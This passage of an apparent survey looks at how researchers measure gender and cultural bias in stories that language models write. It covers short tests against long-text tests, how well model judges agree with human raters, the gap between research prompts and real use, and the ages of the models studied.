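One study's prompts named a city, town or village, but a place is still only a proxy for culture, because residents of the same town can differ in caste, religion and income. The prompts also covered the four layers of culture in Geert Hofstede's model: symbols, heroes, rituals and values. A study that counts only dishes and clothes measures only symbols.

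### Do short tests predict long stories?

Many bias tests use a single sentence or question because the answers are easy to collect and score. Lum and colleagues examined whether such tests predict bias in longer texts. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM for bias about gender and occupation.

One short test used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and asked who "she" was. Another gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "accountant is", and measured the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the longer texts, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of invented users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. The longer texts covered 40 occupations, with 30 or 64 texts for each.

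The researchers calculated three scores. For the longer texts, M is the share of texts about a man and F the share about a woman, for each occupation:

neutrality = average of |M − F|

skew = average of (M − F)

stereotype = average of (share that fits the stereotype − share that goes against it)

A model can look unbiased on one measure and as biased as possible on another. A score of 0 means no bias of that kind, and 1 means the most possible. If a model makes every mechanic a man and every nurse a woman, it scores 1 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 1 for stereotype. If it makes all of them men, it scores 1 for neutrality, 1 for skew and 0 for stereotype.

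Bias scores on short tests didn't predict bias in longer texts. The middle-sized Llama was the least biased of the three Llama models on every short test, but in the longer texts it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three scores for each of three tasks), fewer than the average of three expected by chance. Results for Flan-PaLM were similar. The longer tasks also didn't predict each other, so a model that wrote fairly balanced bedtime stories could still describe users in a biased way. Muthukumarana and colleagues report that the 2025 version of the study found no significant correlation between the standard scores and those for long texts.

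This evidence is limited. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The models are also old, and the study didn't cover race, religion or nationality. But newer results are consistent with it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a nearly perfect score on the short BBQ test, but its stories contained 38 harmful associations, the most of the three Anthropic models in *StereoTales*.

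Short tests may work better for cultural knowledge than for bias. TALES has quiz scores and error counts for six models, and models that did better on the quiz generally made fewer errors in their stories. The rank correlation is 0.77 for the English questions and 0.89 for those in Indian languages. However, the researchers made the quiz from errors in those same stories, and a model that is weak in Hindi will do badly on both. A quiz may help rank models, but it can't show how many errors a story will contain.

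### Language models as readers

Researchers use some language models to label facts in the stories, such as a character's religion, and others to score qualities such as harm or cultural fit.

Labelling is the more reliable use of models, but they label some facts less accurately than others. In the 30 stories that Le Jeune and colleagues checked, the models matched the human reading every time for gender, but only 77% of the time for religion and 73% for professional field and marital status. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, checked how well a model extracted characters' traits from 50 stories. The model found 99% of the traits that the researchers had identified, and 93% of the traits it returned were correct.

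Even a low error rate can distort the count for a group that rarely appears. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the stories about a group but also assigns 2% of all other stories to it. If the group appears in 14 of 100 stories, the expected count is 14 × 0.9 + 86 × 0.02 = 14.3, which is almost right. If it appears in only one, the expected count is 1 × 0.9 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.9. The group would seem nearly three times as common as it is, and about two-thirds of the stories counted would not be about it.

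For judges, the usual measure of agreement is kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement can be high. If two people each reject 90% of the stories at random, they will agree on 82% of them on average.

Models agree with people most when an answer is either right or wrong. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested this agreement on riddles from 57 communities, and *CURE* (2025) on 400 responses from tests of cultural understanding. Other tasks require more interpretation. Models labelled the characters in 100 generated narratives for *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), which used two models, and classified interview scripts as taking an insider's or an outsider's view of a culture for *InsideOut* (2025). *Do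 Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared a Gemini model's scores with one person's on 1,238 responses about the Igbo, a people of Nigeria.

| What the model judged | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a riddle's answer was correct (*CulturalRiddles*) | κ = 0.79 to 0.81 | Similar |
| Whether a cultural answer was correct (*CURE*) | κ = 0.79 | κ = 0.82 |
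| Characters' status (*From Individuals to Interactions*) | 82% to 86% correct | κ = 0.71 |
| The main character (*From Individuals to Interactions*) | 69% to 70% correct | κ = 0.68 |
| Insider or outsider view (*InsideOut*) | κ = −0.16 to 0.53 | κ ≈ 0.60 |
| Emphasis on warmth, initiative, ability and family in bedtime stories (Muthukumarana and colleagues) | κ = 0.18 to 0.36 | α = 0.76 to 0.80, on a similar scale |
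| Cultural fit of stories, Xhosa readers (Ochieng and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.26 to 0.33 | Intraclass correlation of 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Responses about Igbo culture, the two weakest of four criteria (*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*) | κ = 0.10 to 0.11 | Only one person |

Simple agreement can mislead, as the Igbo result shows. On the two weakest criteria, the model and the person gave the same score about 60% of the time, mostly because the person gave nearly everything a zero, yet the model's average scores were about ten times the person's. On another criterion, the two ranked the responses in much the same order (a correlation of 0.88), but the model's average was twice the person's. A judge like this could help compare models but would make all of them look too good. But there was only one human rater, who may have been too strict.

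The results also depend on which model is the judge. In *InsideOut*, OpenAI's o4-mini came close to human agreement, while a small Llama model did worse than chance. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-6 Astra, which judged the bedtime stories, agreed poorly with three people who agreed well with each other. That test used only 50 pairs of stories, and the three people were all young Sinhala speakers with engineering backgrounds, which may have made their views unusually similar.

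Judges also seem to have more trouble with some communities than others. After Ochieng and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no judge's scores reliably tracked those of Xhosa readers. Of the 78 cases in *CURE* where the judge and the human raters disagreed most, 38% concerned distinctions between subgroups. *JuICE* cites a finding that judges often give middling scores in lower-resourced languages. Such scores could hide a difference in quality between English and Swahili stories.

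Using several models to rate harm doesn't solve the problem if they all underrate the same stereotypes. The 23 models in *StereoTales* agreed with each other about harm more than people did. The stereotypes they underrated, such as those about education and income, are also common in the harmful associations they write. Averaging their ratings helped a little, raising the correlation with human ratings to 0.64, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for individual models.

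### Research prompts and real requests

A small change to a prompt can change which biases appear. When Pan and colleagues asked for stories about two characters in an everyday place, the characters mostly helped each other and settled their differences. The researchers worried that such cheerful stories would hide some associations, so they added prompts asking for a mix of good and bad events, or for conflict and disappointment. A study that uses only neutral prompts may therefore miss biases that would appear in a crime story or a family drama.

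Labels for prompts can also be misleading. Le Jeune and colleagues describe one of their instructions as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but in it they asked only for "a focus on fairness and objectivity." Its lack of effect on harmful associations therefore isn't evidence that asking for diverse characters fails.

Some results change even when the prompt stays the same. Muthukumarana and colleagues collected five sets of bedtime stories from each model. In GPT-4.1's sets, the difference in agency words between stories for sons and daughters ranged from about −2% to +3%, so its direction depended on the set. Communion words were 4% to 9% less common in stories for sons in all five sets. A single set of stories is enough to detect a consistent difference like the one in communion words, but not one that changes direction between sets.

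Researchers also often ask for stories of about 200 words or fewer, which leaves a model little room to develop a character beyond a name and a role. The stories in TALES were longer, but the prompts gave only a place and a topic, and Bhagat and colleagues caution that the share of errors might change with more detailed prompts.

Researchers wrote the prompts themselves in every study in the table below, and it isn't clear how closely those prompts resemble what people type. Lum and colleagues noted that little public data existed on how people use these models, and they chose bedtime stories partly because the press had often discussed them in 2023. The studies therefore can't estimate how often an ordinary user gets a biased story. That would require records of actual requests that show, for example, how often people name a culture, supply their own characters or ask for changes to a first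 draft.

### The age of the models

Studies of a model's stories often appear a year or more after the model's release. The table shows which models the main studies tested.

| Study | Published | Models tested | Newest model from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieh and colleagues | 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Claude 2.0, PaLM 2, Llama 2 | 2023 |
| Lum and colleagues | 2024 | Llama 2, Flan-PaLM | 2023 |
| Seth and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 |
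| Rettberg and Wigers | 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 2024 |
| Rooein and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral | 2024 |
| Bhagat and colleagues (TALES) | 2026 | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Aya | 2025 |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 3 | 2025 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-4.1 Nano, plus the 2023 stories | 2025 |
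| Finkley and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.1, Olmo 3 | 2025 |
| McKenna and Tshuma | 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Copilot | In use from September 2025 to February 2026 |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | 2026 | 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 |
| Muthukumarana and colleagues | 2026 | 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 |

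*StereoTales* provides most of the evidence on models released in 2026, which make up about half of the 23 models it tested. It measured which character traits occur together and how characters' origins vary with the prompt language. The newer models produced harmful associations too, including 38 for GLM-5 and 34 for Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese developers.

In the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues collected from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio of agency words to communion words was about 49% higher for sons, compared with 16% across all the models. (They list this model under 2025, but it belongs to the same generation as Claude Opus 4.6.)

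No study in the table took stories from a 2026 model and compared their characters with a reference population, masked their cultural markers or had local readers mark their errors. The findings on omission, templated localization and cultural accuracy therefore come from older models. Muthukumarana and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to judge bedtime stories, but not to write any of them.

Researchers often can't fill these gaps by rerunning an old study, because companies withdraw their models, as Nguyen and colleagues found. But if a study published its generated stories, as *StereoTales* did, researchers can still use them to investigate new questions.
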